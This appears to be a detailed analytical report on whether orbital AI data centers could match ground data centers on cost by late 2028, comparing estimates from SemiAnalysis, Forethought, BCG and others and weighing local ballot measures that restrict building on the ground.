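Short seller Jim Chanos interpreted the figure in the least believable of these senses. According to TechRadar, he took it to mean $5 trillion per gigawatt of compute. That is 100 times $50 billion, so he must have multiplied the full cost of a data center on the ground, including chips. He also treated Corio's upper limit as her estimate. He only converted her remark into dollars, so his $5 trillion figure adds no evidence.

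If Chanos's reading were correct, one gigawatt in orbit would cost almost three times SpaceX's market value of about $1.8 trillion. Adding 0.83 gigawatts a month, enough to match SpaceX's planned pace on the ground, would cost over $4 trillion a month, which is more than the whole US economy produces in that time. At that cost, the forecast would be wrong however severe the power shortage on Earth became.

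Chanos was already pessimistic about SpaceX and about renting out computing power in general. In a June debate described by 凤凰网, he said that companies that buy chips, house them in someone else's data center and rent them out could expect pre-tax returns of only 5 to 8 percent a year. His opponent, the technology investor Val Zlatev, partly agreed but pointed out that some of these companies sell much of their capacity at spot prices, which were then soaring. If returns are as low as Chanos expects, even a doubling of costs in orbit would ruin the business, so it would hardly matter whether the true multiple is 100.

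### How long orbital compute would take to pay for itself

SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, has given investors a far more optimistic view of computing on the ground. On the August earnings call, he said the current market meant "a less than one year payback on our new capital deployments for compute", according to SpaceX's transcript. Payback is the time compute takes to earn back what it cost to build. TechRadar dates the claim to October, so Johnsen may have repeated it on the next call. Bavto (2026), writing for the data center marketplace Baxtel, noted that Johnsen never said which costs he was counting. They might include power equipment, cooling, land and financing, or only the chips.

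The claim is plausible at current rents. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Google had agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, or about $100,000 per chip per year. At two kilowatts per chip, that is $50 billion a year for each gigawatt of capacity, about what a gigawatt costs to build. SpaceX would then recover its money in about a year, not counting running costs, and sooner if it builds for less than the usual price. Morningstar calculates a payback of less than a month by combining the $2.7 million per megawatt from the deleted disclosure with the rent Anthropic pays, but this presumably omits the chips, by far the largest expense.

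The investment site TIKR combined Johnsen's claim with Corio's. If compute on the ground pays for itself in a year, and compute in orbit costs 100 times as much but earns the same rent, the payback takes 100 years. If it costs 10 times as much, the payback takes 10 years. The arithmetic is correct, but TIKR, like Chanos, applies the multiple to the whole cost, including chips. TIKR also assumes that today's rents last indefinitely and that running costs take the same share of income in orbit as on the ground.

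The table repeats TIKR's calculation for the other meanings of Corio's figure, with rent of $50 billion a year per gigawatt. The chips cost $35 billion, except where the multiple applies to them too.

| What costs 100 times as much in orbit | Total cost per gigawatt | Payback at today's rents |
|---|---|---|
| The whole data center | $5 trillion | 100 years |
| Everything except the chips | $1.5 trillion | 31 years |
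| The energy supply | $340 billion | 7 years |
| Nothing (the estimate at today's launch prices) | $80 billion to $285 billion | 1.6 to 5.7 years |

A satellite that lasts five years has to earn back its cost in that time. If computing on the ground earns back its cost in one year, SpaceX could spend up to five times as much in orbit and still recover its money, ignoring interest. In TIKR's milder case, orbit costs ten times as much, a tenth of Corio's ceiling, and payback takes ten years, twice the satellite's life. Orbital compute would therefore lose money even if Corio's figure were ten times too high.

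On the other hand, if the true multiple is two or three, today's rents would cover it comfortably. An operator that had chips but couldn't get power for them on the ground might then launch them at a profit, even though a chip on the ground would earn more. This is the best financial argument for Musk's forecast, and it depends on compute remaining scarce. If rents halved by late 2028, SpaceX could afford a multiple of only two and a half. That is below the middle of the range estimated above, and SpaceX's own building would help push rents down.

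### The Suncatcher paper's $200 per kilogram

Google's researchers had published a much more favorable comparison a year before Corio spoke. In the Suncatcher paper, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues didn't try to price a complete orbital data center. EETOP's *谷歌TPU成功上天* (2026) explains that they didn't yet know how heavy such a satellite would be, so they used a second-generation Starlink satellite as a stand-in and compared the cost of launching it with what a ground data center spends on power for its servers. The calculation spreads the launch cost over the satellite's power and its working life:

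*launch cost per kilowatt per year = launch price × mass ÷ (power × lifetime)*

With the Starlink satellite's 575 kilograms and 28 kilowatts, a launch price of $200 per kilogram and a life of five years:

200 × 575 ÷ (28 × 5) ≈ $821 per kilowatt per year

A kilowatt used around the clock for a year is 8,760 kilowatt-hours, so launching the satellite costs the same as buying electricity at 9.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what US industrial customers pay. At today's launch prices of $1,500 to $4,000 per kilogram, the equivalent electricity price is between 70 cents and $1.88 per kilowatt-hour, or roughly 7 to 20 times as much.

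The researchers based their hopes for $200 per kilogram on SpaceX's record. According to EETOP, they found that the company's cost per kilogram had fallen by 20 percent each time the total mass it had launched into orbit doubled. Ten doublings at that rate cut the cost by almost nine-tenths (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). To reach $200, SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tons, which the researchers equate to about 1,800 Starship flights, with parts that fly 100 times each. That is more than 200 tons per flight. At Johnsen's figure of 100 tons, it would take 3,700 flights. Johnsen told investors in August that Starship is meant to cut launch costs to a tenth of Falcon 9's, which would bring today's prices down to $150 to $400.

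The comparison includes only the cost of launch for computing in space and the cost of electricity for computing on the ground. It leaves out the cost of building the satellite, spare chips and ground stations, as well as the cost of a data center's building and cooling on Earth. Some press summaries don't make this clear. 界面 reported that Google's researchers expect the cost of computing in space to approach the level on the ground around 2035, but the calculation only shows the cost of launch approaching the cost of electricity.

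The most important omission is the cost of building the satellites. At $200 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of AI1s would cost only $3.6 billion, which is little compared with the cost of the chips. But building the satellites would still cost $18 billion to $180 billion on the assumptions used above, bringing the total to between 1.1 and 4 times the cost of a ground data center and five years of its electricity. To reach parity, SpaceX would therefore need both cheap launches and satellites that it could build for not much more than $1,000 per kilogram.

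### Do Corio and the Suncatcher team disagree?

When Google announced Suncatcher in November 2025, Travis Beals, who leads the project, and his team thought it could become economical by 2035, according to Semafor's *Google wants to build solar powered data centers in space*, though Beals added that "there's no certainty". On 1 October 2026, the day the prototype launched, he told NPR that he did not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on the ground within the next five years, TechRadar reports. By that estimate, orbit would have no cost advantage before about October 2031, almost three years after the date in Musk's forecast. Will Marshall, chief executive of Planet, Google's partner on the satellites, told NPR in April that the date was debatable.

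Beals's view fits the paper, since there is no reason to expect an advantage by 2031 if the launch price reaches $200 in the mid-2030s. It also fits Corio's remark if she was thinking of present costs. She was advising companies that need computing power now, while the paper describes what would become possible after thousands of Starship flights. A company can consistently think that something is absurdly expensive today and worth researching for the next decade.

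There is a real conflict only if Corio meant that a large fleet would cost 100 times as much in total. At $4,000 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of satellites like the Starlink one in the paper would cost about $82 billion, less than twice the cost of building a gigawatt on the ground. Building the satellites would have to account for nearly all of the remaining $4.9 trillion. Costs would then have to fall by 40 percent every year for nine years to match those on the ground by 2035, and cheaper rockets could contribute very little to that. It is hard to believe that Google would pursue Suncatcher if its own engineers expected such high costs, so Corio probably meant something narrower or was speaking loosely.

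None of these Google statements includes a cost for late 2028. Beals's implies that computing will still be more expensive in orbit, but not by how much. The launch estimates suggest that SpaceX would have to absorb the extra cost, or pass it on to customers, on a very large scale. Bringing the launch price down to $200, the level Google's researchers think is needed, would take 370,000 tons of cargo, enough for about 21 gigawatts of AI1s. If AI satellites made up most of that cargo, SpaceX would have to launch some 20 gigawatts of them at higher prices first.

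## What other cost estimates find, and when they expect parity

Most estimates published in 2026 put the cost of orbital compute at one and a half to seven times the cost on the ground. The earliest parity date among them is 2029. The estimates are hard to compare because they count different things, so this section starts with a model simple enough to check by hand.

### A cost model for one gigawatt

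The cost of a year of usable compute in orbit is:

*(chips + satellites + launch + ground links) ÷ (years of life × share of capacity in use)*

A data center on the ground needs a building and power equipment instead of satellites and a launch, and its owner also pays for electricity and staff. The share of capacity in use accounts for failed chips and time lost to faults. It also replaces a separate insurance cost, because a company with thousands of satellites would probably bear its own losses rather than pay premiums.

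Most of the inputs below come from Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who priced a cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips drawing 30.5 kilowatts. The table scales their prices to a gigawatt. They expect a building to last 15 years, so five years of computing account for a third of its cost. They price electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. For the satellites, the table uses $22 per watt. Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space startup Varda, estimates that current Starlink satellites cost this much. *Crunching the numbers* (2026), an article from The Economist, reports his estimate. The launch cost assumes the AI1's 17,900 tons per gigawatt and the Falcon Heavy rocket's price of about $1,500 per kilogram.

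| One gigawatt for five years | Orbit | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $32 billion | $32 billion |
| Satellite bodies, panels and radiators | $22 billion | |
| Launch | $26.9 billion | |
| Building and power equipment (a third of $12.5 billion) | | $4.2 billion |
| Electricity | | $4.1 billion |
| Ground links and operations, or staff and upkeep | $3.4 billion | $0.7 billion |
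| Total | $84.3 billion | $41.0 billion |
| Share of capacity in use | 79% | 95% |
| Cost per gigawatt-year of usable compute | $21.3 billion | $8.6 billion |

By this estimate, orbital compute costs about 2.5 times as much as compute on the ground. Both costs are well below the $50 billion a year that a gigawatt now earns in rent. The model leaves out interest. Including it would widen the gap, because Nishball and colleagues think investors would want a 15 percent return on orbital projects, compared with 10.3 percent on the ground. The figure for ground links assumes a large fleet sharing the same stations. For a small fleet in 2026, their prices imply a cost of about $8 billion for ground links.

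The 79 percent comes from launching 20 percent more chips than needed and losing 5 percent of the time to radiation faults (0.95 ÷ 1.2). Two other sources give almost the same number. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev 2026), a paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that losing 10 percent of satellites a year raises the cost of the remaining compute by 27 percent over five years, which is equivalent to a share of 79 percent. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of chips fail each year, as in one of Meta's clusters on the ground, which leaves an average of 80 percent working over five years. The agreement supports the arithmetic, but nobody has measured the failure rate of a large fleet in orbit.

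### Which input matters most

The next table changes the orbital inputs and leaves the ground cost at $8.6 billion.

| Change | Cost per gigawatt-year in orbit | Multiple of ground cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $21.3 billion | 2.5 |
| Launch at $3,360 per kilogram (Falcon 9 list price) | $29.8 billion | 3.4 |
| Launch at $1,000 | $19.1 billion | 2.2 |
| Launch at $200 | $15.4 billion | 1.8 |
| Launch at $100 | $15.0 billion | 1.7 |
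| Satellites at $49 per watt | $28.2 billion | 3.3 |
| Satellites at $5 per watt | $17.0 billion | 2.0 |
| Chips and satellites last three years | $35.0 billion | 4.1 |
| Chips and satellites last seven years | $15.5 billion | 1.8 |
| Launch at $200 and satellites at $5 per watt | $11.1 billion | 1.3 |
| Launch at $100, satellites at $5 per watt, 95% of capacity in use | $8.9 billion | 1.0 |

The launch price has the largest effect on the initial cost, which falls by $58 billion if the price drops from the Falcon 9 list price to $100 per kilogram. Working life has the largest effect on the cost per year, but only if the satellites wear out sooner than equipment on the ground. If new chips made old ones obsolete after three years both in orbit and on the ground, ground costs would rise too, and the ratio of orbital to ground costs would be 2.7 instead of 4.1.

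Cutting the launch price from $1,500 to $200 closes a good part of the gap, but a further cut to $100 makes little difference because launch is then a small part of the total. Even if launch were free, orbit would cost 1.7 times as much as the ground. The remaining gap comes from the cost of the satellites and of the chips that stop working. With 79 percent of the chips in use, the chips and ground links alone cost $9.0 billion per usable gigawatt-year, slightly more than the entire ground data center. Parity therefore requires cheap launch, cheap satellites and reliable chips.

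Free sunlight also saves little, because electricity is only $4.1 billion of the $41 billion cost on the ground. Avoiding the cost of the building and staff as well would bring the total saving to at most $9 billion, and the ground links would use up more than a third of that. This leaves $5.6 billion for satellites and launch combined, or about $310 per kilogram, even if chips fail no more often in orbit than on the ground.

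### Launch prices, past and projected

Takshashila Institution's *Data Centres in Space* (2025) lists $10,000 per kilogram for an Atlas V rocket in 2015, $1,500 for a Falcon Heavy in 2025 and a projected $200 for Starship in 2035. Sources disagree more about the Falcon 9, which SpaceX flies far more often. Turyshev divides its published price of $74 million by its maximum payload of 22 tons to get the $3,360 used above. Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal* gives roughly $3,600. Nishball and colleagues use $1,400 to $1,800, and the consultancy Bain & Company uses about $600.

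Part of this spread probably reflects the difference between what SpaceX charges and what it spends. *Crunching the numbers* puts the company's costs at about a quarter of its prices, or roughly $375 per kilogram on a Falcon Heavy and $850 on a Falcon 9. SpaceX would be launching its own satellites, so cost is arguably the right figure to use, and using it lowers the multiple in the model to about two. But while rockets are scarce, SpaceX can't sell the flights that carry AI satellites to other customers or use them for Starlink.

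Forethought guesses that each Starship costs $90 million to build, and spreads that cost over the number of times each part flies. The first cost per kilogram below is based on Forethought's payloads of 150 to 200 tons, and the second on Johnsen's 100 tons.

| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost per flight | Per kilogram, Forethought's payload | Per kilogram at 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
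| 1 | 1 | $95 million | $475 | $950 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | $228 | $410 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | $93 | $140 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | $51 | $76 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | $19 | $29 |

SpaceX is still near the top of this table. It has not yet flown a ship twice, and its recent flights carried a little over 50 tons each. At $95 million a flight, that is about $1,800 per kilogram, so Starship is probably no cheaper per kilogram today than a Falcon Heavy. Flying each ship ten times would make it much cheaper. If SpaceX routinely reuses boosters by late 2028 and has begun to reuse ships, $140 to $410 per kilogram seems a reasonable guess for its own cost. The model then gives a multiple of 1.8 to 1.9, provided satellites still cost $22 per watt.

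### Where "three times the cost" comes from

In June 2026 the Barclays analyst Brendan Lynch reported that capacity costs about three times as much per megawatt in orbit as on the ground. Awesome Capital's *SpaceX IPO Lifts Off As Data Center Race Moves From Ashburn* (2026) reproduces much of Lynch's report, which puts the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity and running it for five years at about $51 billion in orbit and $16 billion on the ground. These figures are almost certainly McCalip's. In March *Crunching the numbers* reported that McCalip's online calculator, which compares the two costs, gave $51.1 billion and $15.9 billion.

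McCalip's result depends a good deal on its inputs, which are a launch price of $500 per kilogram, 37 watts of computing per kilogram of satellite, $22 per watt for the satellite and sunlight 98 percent of the time. The totals leave out the chips. Adding the $32 billion of chips from the model above to both totals lowers the multiple from 3.2 to 1.7.

The assumed launch price, by contrast, makes orbit look cheaper than it is now. Lynch described the threefold cost as current and blamed it mainly on launch, but the $51 billion estimate assumes $500 per kilogram, while the report gives a present price of $1,500. At 37 watts per kilogram, a gigawatt weighs 27,000 tons, so paying the full $1,500 would add $27 billion and make orbit almost five times as expensive as the ground, again excluding chips. Lynch's "three times" is closer to a forecast for an early Starship than to a measure of costs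 in 2026.

An article carried by the Lifeboat Foundation gives the baseline as $42.4 billion, so McCalip has also changed the settings at least once. McCalip is more hopeful than the number suggests. Six Colors' *Are orbital data centers economically viable?* (2026) quotes McCalip telling Ars Technica in March that the economics are "really close", and that this is not a bad position for someone who owns both SpaceX and xAI.

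The calculator can also show orbit reaching cost parity with the ground. Philip Johnston, who runs the startup Starcloud, expects its satellites to deliver 70 watts per kilogram and to cost less than $5 per watt without chips. With those inputs, the orbital total falls to $16.7 billion, 5 percent more than the total on the ground. A launch price of $200 per kilogram lowers it to $12.1 billion, and a chip failure rate of 5 percent a year instead of 9 percent lowers it to $11.1 billion. Johnston has an obvious interest in these numbers, and Starcloud has yet to build such a satellite. Even if all the numbers prove right, orbit would be only about a tenth cheaper once the cost of the chips is included.

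The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie also estimates a factor of three, apparently using a different method. *Orbital Data Centres Cost Three Times More Than Terrestrial Alternatives*, published in June 2026, estimates that a gigawatt in orbit would cost $170 billion, about 60 percent of it for launch and satellites. Parity would require a 70 percent reduction, which the firm thinks is possible only if launch costs keep falling exponentially. But by the firm's own breakdown, even if launch and satellites were free, the remaining costs would be about $68 billion, more than the entire cost of a data center on the ground, which is under $57 billion. The computing hardware would also have to become cheaper, presumably by becoming more like the hardware on the ground.

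### Studies that give a date or a threshold

Turyshev asks how cheap launch and satellite construction must be for orbit to compete at all. The condition, leaving out some smaller terms, is:

*(launch price + building cost per kilogram) × kilograms per kilowatt ≤ ground cost per kilowatt*

Turyshev puts the ground cost, meaning the building and its power and cooling equipment without chips, at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that with satellites of 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch and construction together must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Each $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links or operations lowers that limit by $25 per kilogram. The AI1 should weigh less than half as much per kilowatt, which would raise the limit to between $560 and $2,230. But the comparison favors orbit, because it compares the cost of a satellite that lasts five years with the full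 price of a building that lasts much longer.

Turyshev gives no date for parity but concludes that the best early uses are processing data collected in space and adding computers to communications satellites, because each either reduces the cost of sending data to the ground or shares that cost with another business. Musk's forecast depends on the hardest case, replacing general computing for users on Earth.

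Forethought compares the five-year costs of a one-gigawatt data center on the ground and in orbit, including $25.6 billion for chips in every case. The ground data center costs $36.8 billion to $42.5 billion, depending on how it gets its power. The orbital one costs $48.2 billion with launch at $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Forethought therefore expects parity at about $100 per kilogram, within three to five years of May 2026 (mid-2029 to mid-2031) if Starship stays on schedule. It doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030.

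Forethought's estimate is the most favorable to orbit of the detailed ones because it assumes cheap rockets, cheap satellites and a smaller penalty for broken chips. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, its total leaves $9.4 billion, or $9.40 per watt, for satellites, launch and spare capacity. McCalip puts Starlink satellites at $22 per watt before launch. To account for broken chips, Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips, reasoning that an owner on Earth would have to buy replacement chips too. Nishball and colleagues in effect charge orbit for the lost chips as well. With launch at $200 per kilogram and satellites at $5 per watt, Forethought's method would lower the multiple in the model above from 1.3 to about 1.15.

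The widely quoted possibility of near-parity in the early 2030s also comes from Nishball and colleagues. It appears in their "Elon Musk" scenario, in which construction of new data centers on Earth peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades, while chip production keeps growing, helped by SpaceX's planned Terafab plant. Part of the convergence therefore comes from data centers on Earth becoming more expensive. In their main scenario, compute in orbit costs 4.4 times as much as on Earth in 2026, about 30 percent more by the early 2030s, and reaches parity around 2040. Even this timeline assumes that engineers largely solve the problems of radiation and broken chips, and that satellites launched from 2032 last ten years instead of five.

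The consultancies are divided. BCG estimates that computing in orbit costs $660 million to $750 million per megawatt over 20 years, or 2.5 to 3 times the $230 million to $300 million it costs on the ground. That ratio would fall to about 1.5 if launch prices drop by two-thirds and satellites lose half their weight within a decade. It would reach 1.1 only with full Starship economics and a satellite failure rate of 5 percent. BCG attributes half the orbital cost, $330 million to $375 million per megawatt, to chips. This is more than the total cost on the ground, so BCG must assume that orbit uses many more chips or much more expensive ones. BCG expects orbit to take 10 to 15 percent of the AI data center market by 2040, whereas Musk's forecast, if it covers the whole world, implies that orbit will provide most new compute in 2028.

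Bain finds that a 100-megawatt fleet in orbit would cost only about 50 percent more per kilowatt than computing on Earth, and thinks orbit could become cheaper by the mid-2030s if launch prices fall to $50 to $100 per kilogram. Its estimate is lower than BCG's partly because it starts from a low launch price of $600 per kilogram. But Bain's figures are difficult to reconcile. It says a gigawatt would need about 1,000 Falcon 9 launches, which would carry 23,000 tons, so 100 megawatts would need 2,300 tons. Launching that much at $600 per kilogram would cost $1.4 billion. Bain says launch would cost more than the computing hardware, but at SemiAnalysis's prices the hardware for 100 megawatts would cost over $3 billion.

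iTiger's *Not Science Fiction!* reports a Deutsche Bank model in which a gigawatt in orbit costs at least seven times as much to build as one on the ground, falling to four times later this decade and to parity in the 2030s. The article's headline gives an earlier date for parity, "by 2030". BNP Paribas, according to SatNews (2026), estimates that launching a gigawatt would cost more than $100 billion at present prices, twice the price of a complete data center on the ground, and that orbit becomes viable when launch prices fall below about $300 per kilogram. BCG puts the same launch at $30 billion. Even at the highest launch price BNP Paribas gives, $3,600 per kilogram, its estimate implies satellites weighing at least 28 kilograms per kilowatt, compared with 20 for BCG's.

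| Estimate | What it compares | Launch price per kilogram | Orbit as a multiple of ground | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCalip, in *Crunching the numbers* | Building and five years' running, without chips | $500 | 3.2 | No date |
| Lynch (Barclays), in Awesome Capital | Apparently the same | $500, if the figures are McCalip's | 3 | No threat to ground data centers for ten years |
| Nishball and colleagues | Everything, per hour of usable chip time | $1,400 to $1,800 | 4.4 | About 2040, or nearly by the early 2030s if ground building stalls |
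| Forethought | Everything, over five years | $250, $100 or $50 | 1.3, 0.9 or 0.8 | 2029 to 2031 |
| Turyshev | Building and equipment, without chips | Unknown to be solved for | None given | When launch and construction cost $250 to $1,000 |
| Wood Mackenzie | A whole data center | Not stated | Over 3 | After a 70 percent cost reduction |
| BCG | Everything, over 20 years | $1,500 | 2.5 to 3 | Not within ten years |
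| Bain & Company | Cost per kilowatt | $600 | 1.5 | Mid-2030s |
| Deutsche Bank, in iTiger | Building one gigawatt | Not stated | At least 7 | 2030s |
| BNP Paribas, in SatNews | Launch alone, against a whole ground data center | $1,500 to $3,600 | Over 2 | Below $300 |

All the parity dates fall after the end of 2028. Deutsche Bank's "four times" is the most direct estimate for late 2028. If the premium in SemiAnalysis's main scenario shrinks at a steady rate between 2026 and the early 2030s, it will be about two and a half times in late 2028.

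### SpaceX's case, point by point

In the June interview that 张 reported, Johnsen argued that computing in orbit saves money in other ways besides the fivefold energy yield of the solar panels. The panels need no protective glass, the operator rents no land, and a satellite can simply radiate its heat away. Johnsen also said that satellites get cheaper as production grows, while power, cooling, land and regulation on the ground keep getting more expensive, and that Starship will make launch ten times cheaper than Falcon.

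Solar panels collect more energy in orbit than on the ground, three to five times as much according to Forethought and up to eight times according to Lynch. In the model, the extra sunlight can save at most the $4.1 billion that electricity would cost on the ground. That would pay to launch 17,900 tons of satellites at about $230 per kilogram, with nothing left for the satellites themselves. A higher yield wouldn't increase the saving. It would only make the panels smaller, and SpaceX has already designed the AI1's panels for sunlight in orbit.

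Land matters even less. The building and its power equipment account for $4.2 billion of the five-year cost on the ground, and the land under the building can only be a fraction of that. Johnsen's argument about cooling is stronger. Forethought estimates that radiators would make up 2 to 4.5 percent of the cost in orbit, or $0.7 billion to $2.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $3 billion for cooling on the ground. That saving is small compared with the $22 billion for satellites.

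Cheaper chips would make orbit more expensive relative to ground data centers, which use the same chips, because launch and satellites would become a larger share of the orbital total. If the price of chips halved, the orbital total would fall to $17.3 billion per gigawatt-year and the ground total to $5.3 billion, so orbit would cost 3.3 times as much instead of 2.5. Johnsen argued that costs will fall because a satellite's main cost is silicon, which gets cheaper with each generation of chips. That argument holds only for the parts of a satellite that a data center doesn't need, such as the folding panels, which mass production should make cheaper.

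Ground costs are probably rising. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a site connected to the grid costs $12 million to $15 million per megawatt, and one with its own generators $15 million to $20 million, with power at 11 to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using the highest of these construction and power costs raises the ground cost in the model to $10.0 billion per gigawatt-year, and orbit still costs 2.1 times as much. For the ground cost to match the orbital cost in the model, the building and its equipment would have to cost about $190 billion per gigawatt, about 15 times what they cost now.

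The research firm Futurum makes a related argument in *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap*. Its analyst Brendan Burke puts the cost of orbit at $75 per watt and the ground at $17, both without chips, and notes that Nvidia's next large systems may cost $100 per watt. If that $100 includes the chips, as seems likely, most of the increase would apply in orbit too. Burke's comparison is more useful for judging which ground sites orbit would undercut first. In a press release, Futurum says it expects these to be sites without a grid connection, since existing connections keep other sites cheap.

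Launch is the strongest part of Johnsen's case. A tenfold reduction from Falcon prices would bring the multiple down to 1.8 or 1.9. If satellite costs also fell to $5 per watt and launch prices to $200, and ground costs rose to the top of SemiAnalysis's ranges, orbit would cost only about 12 percent more. SpaceX might accept that premium for speed. But it would need most of these improvements at once, and its satellites would have to cost less than a quarter as much per watt as today's Starlinks.

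### Why the estimates run from 3 times to 100 times

Much of the spread appears within a single study. The table shows the multiples that SemiAnalysis's 2026 prices give for one 30.5-kilowatt cluster.

| Cost compared | Orbit | Ground | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cost, with chips | $4.1 million | $1.4 million | 2.9 |
| All costs, per chip per hour | $8.64 | $2.37 | 3.6 |
| The same, allowing for failures and faults | $10.91 | $2.49 | 4.4 |
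| Initial cost, without chips | $3.1 million | $0.38 million | 8 |
| Everything except chips and operations, per chip per hour | $6.29 | $0.36 | 17 |

Either 3 or 17 can be correctly quoted from this one model. The highest figure excludes the chips and spreads the satellite's cost over 5 years but the building's over 15. Differences in scale can widen the range further, so Corio's "up to 100 times" could be true of a one-kilowatt prototype and BCG's 2.5 to 3 times of a large fleet.

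Cost estimates also depend on the launch date. BCG assumes that companies have already solved the technical and manufacturing problems, and McCalip assumes a launch price that no customer can yet get. A satellite launched next month would have neither advantage. The SemiAnalysis cluster is closer to that case, and its satellite costs $49 per watt before launch, more than twice McCalip's estimate for a Starlink.

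## Whether building on Earth is blocked: permits, grid connections and the November 2026 votes

None of the cost estimates has orbital compute as cheap as ground compute by the end of 2028, so lower cost can't justify Musk's forecast, but a lack of available ground sites could. A company earns nothing from chips it has no powered building for, so it might accept the extra cost of orbit.

### How late a ground site must be before orbit pays

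At current rents, a gigawatt of compute brings in about $50 billion a year. In the cost model used earlier, a year of usable compute costs $8.6 billion per gigawatt on the ground and $21.3 billion in orbit. An owner who can't get a ground site could therefore pay almost six times the ground cost before losing money.

Most owners can get a site eventually, so they have to compare launching now with waiting. Suppose an owner already has a gigawatt of chips that will be worth running for five years from today. A rocket is ready, but the ground site is *d* years away. With rent of *R* billion dollars a year and the costs and failure rates from the same model, the owner's profit in billions is:

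*launch now: 5 × 0.79 × R − 84.3*

*wait for the site: (5 − d) × 0.95 × R − 41.0*

The two are equal when *d* = 0.84 + 45.6 ÷ *R*. The table gives the result in months, along with the same calculation for a launch price of $200 per kilogram.

| Launch price per kilogram | Rent of $50 billion a year | Rent of $25 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 21 months | 32 months |
| $200 | 15 months | 20 months |

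At today's rents and launch prices, orbit pays only if the ground site would be ready at least 21 months later than the rocket. Some sites are that late, so the scarcity argument holds for them. But a two-year queue for Starship would cancel out a two-year queue for a grid connection. An owner who expects the delay can also put off buying chips.

Rents matter as much as delays. If rents are below about $21 billion a year, computing in orbit loses money at today's launch prices, however long the wait on the ground. As SpaceX and its rivals build more compute, whether in orbit or on Earth, customers will pay less to escape a shortage. Musk warned on 8 November that SpaceX's revenue will drop if compute gets cheap, Phillips reported.

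The lack of a grid connection is also not a sufficient reason to put chips in orbit, because a data center can generate its own power. Doing so adds about $6.5 billion per gigawatt over five years at SemiAnalysis's highest prices, whereas going to orbit adds $43 billion. The owner would choose gas turbines unless the authorities refused to permit those as well. Companies would therefore turn to orbit only if authorities widely refused sites and generators. The best evidence that this might happen comes from the American elections held three days after Musk posted his forecast.

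### What voters decided on 3 November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and voters sided with limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Musk, who had spent heavily on the losing side, broke his Election Day silence on X a little after 1 a.m. the next morning by posting "Data centers in space looking pretty appealing right now" (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Musk Says "Data Centers In Space Looking Pretty Appealing Right Now"*). The post adds nothing to his forecast because it includes no date or quantity, but it shows how closely he connects the case for orbit with opposition to data centers on the ground.

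The measures do quite different things. The table regroups the list in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election reference site Ballotpedia.

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centers | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
| Banned most data centers, or only large ones | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
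| Paused development for six months | 3 | Maine 3 |
| Imposed zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 |
| Refused a rezoning, a new land use or a negotiating outline | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 |
| Took a non-binding position against data centers | 9 | Illinois 7, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
| Rejected an extra review of large developments | 1 | North Dakota 1 |

Nine of the 40 results are not legally binding. Of the other 31, 20 ban or pause construction, and some of the remaining 11 will be nearly as effective at stopping it. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any project that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and an AI campus of any size would use more than 20 megawatts.

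These rules apply only to particular towns and counties in ten states, more than half of them in Ohio, and a developer turned away by one town can try another. None of the measures was in Texas or in Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centers in the world. The 41 places also aren't a random sample, because people seldom organize a ballot measure unless someone has proposed a data center there or residents fear one. The 40 to 1 result is therefore weak evidence of how an average town would vote.

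Other results from the same day suggest that the opposition is still broad. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept Texas* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. This will probably make officials elsewhere more reluctant to support such projects.

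How long this lasts depends partly on voters' reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of the expansion. Developers can address electricity costs by paying for their own power and grid upgrades, but money helps less with the other two.

State governments can do far more than towns, and the elections may have had a larger effect at the state level. Democrats who campaigned against the data center boom won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The party will also control at least 50 of the country's 99 state legislative chambers, which it last did before the 2010 elections. But many Democrats want the tax revenue from data centers, so Democratic control doesn't mean a chamber will oppose them. Some Republicans have also opposed construction. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor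 of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits on 21 September, six weeks before he lost the election.

Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, promised voters a moratorium. According to Stanciuc, it would last until Texas had new laws on property rights, air quality, and water and power use. Lawmakers will have their first chance to pass these laws in the coming session, which ends by the middle of 2027. The Texas legislature normally meets every other year, so the next regular session is not until 2029. The Democratic House and Republican Senate could quite possibly fail to agree in the coming session. If they do, and the governor doesn't call a special session, a moratorium on those terms might cover the whole period of Musk's forecast.

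### Goldman Sachs's 45 percent

Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to tighten their rules hold 45 percent of planned US data center capacity, and Tiarsmith reports that Texas has nearly 25 percent. Texas therefore accounts for more than half of the estimate, and it had no local measures on the ballot. If Hinojosa's moratorium is short or full of exceptions, tighter rules would mainly affect the other states, which hold only about 20 percent.

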